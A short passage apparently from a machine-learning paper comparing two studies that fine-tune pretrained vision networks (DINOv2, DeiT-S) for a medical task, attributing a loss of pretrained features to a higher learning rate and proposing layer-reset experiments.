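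Part of this loss may come from the learning rate. Zu and colleagues used 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 that Matsoukas and colleagues used for their pretrained networks, and larger steps can move weights further from their starting values. Zu and colleagues also didn't reset any layers, so their results can't show which changes the medical task required. The DINOv2 layers might be critical, or many might still work with their pretrained weights despite the large change in the network's output. Resetting each layer of these networks, at both learning rates, would show how much the robustness of DeiT-S depends on fine-tuning at a low learning rate.
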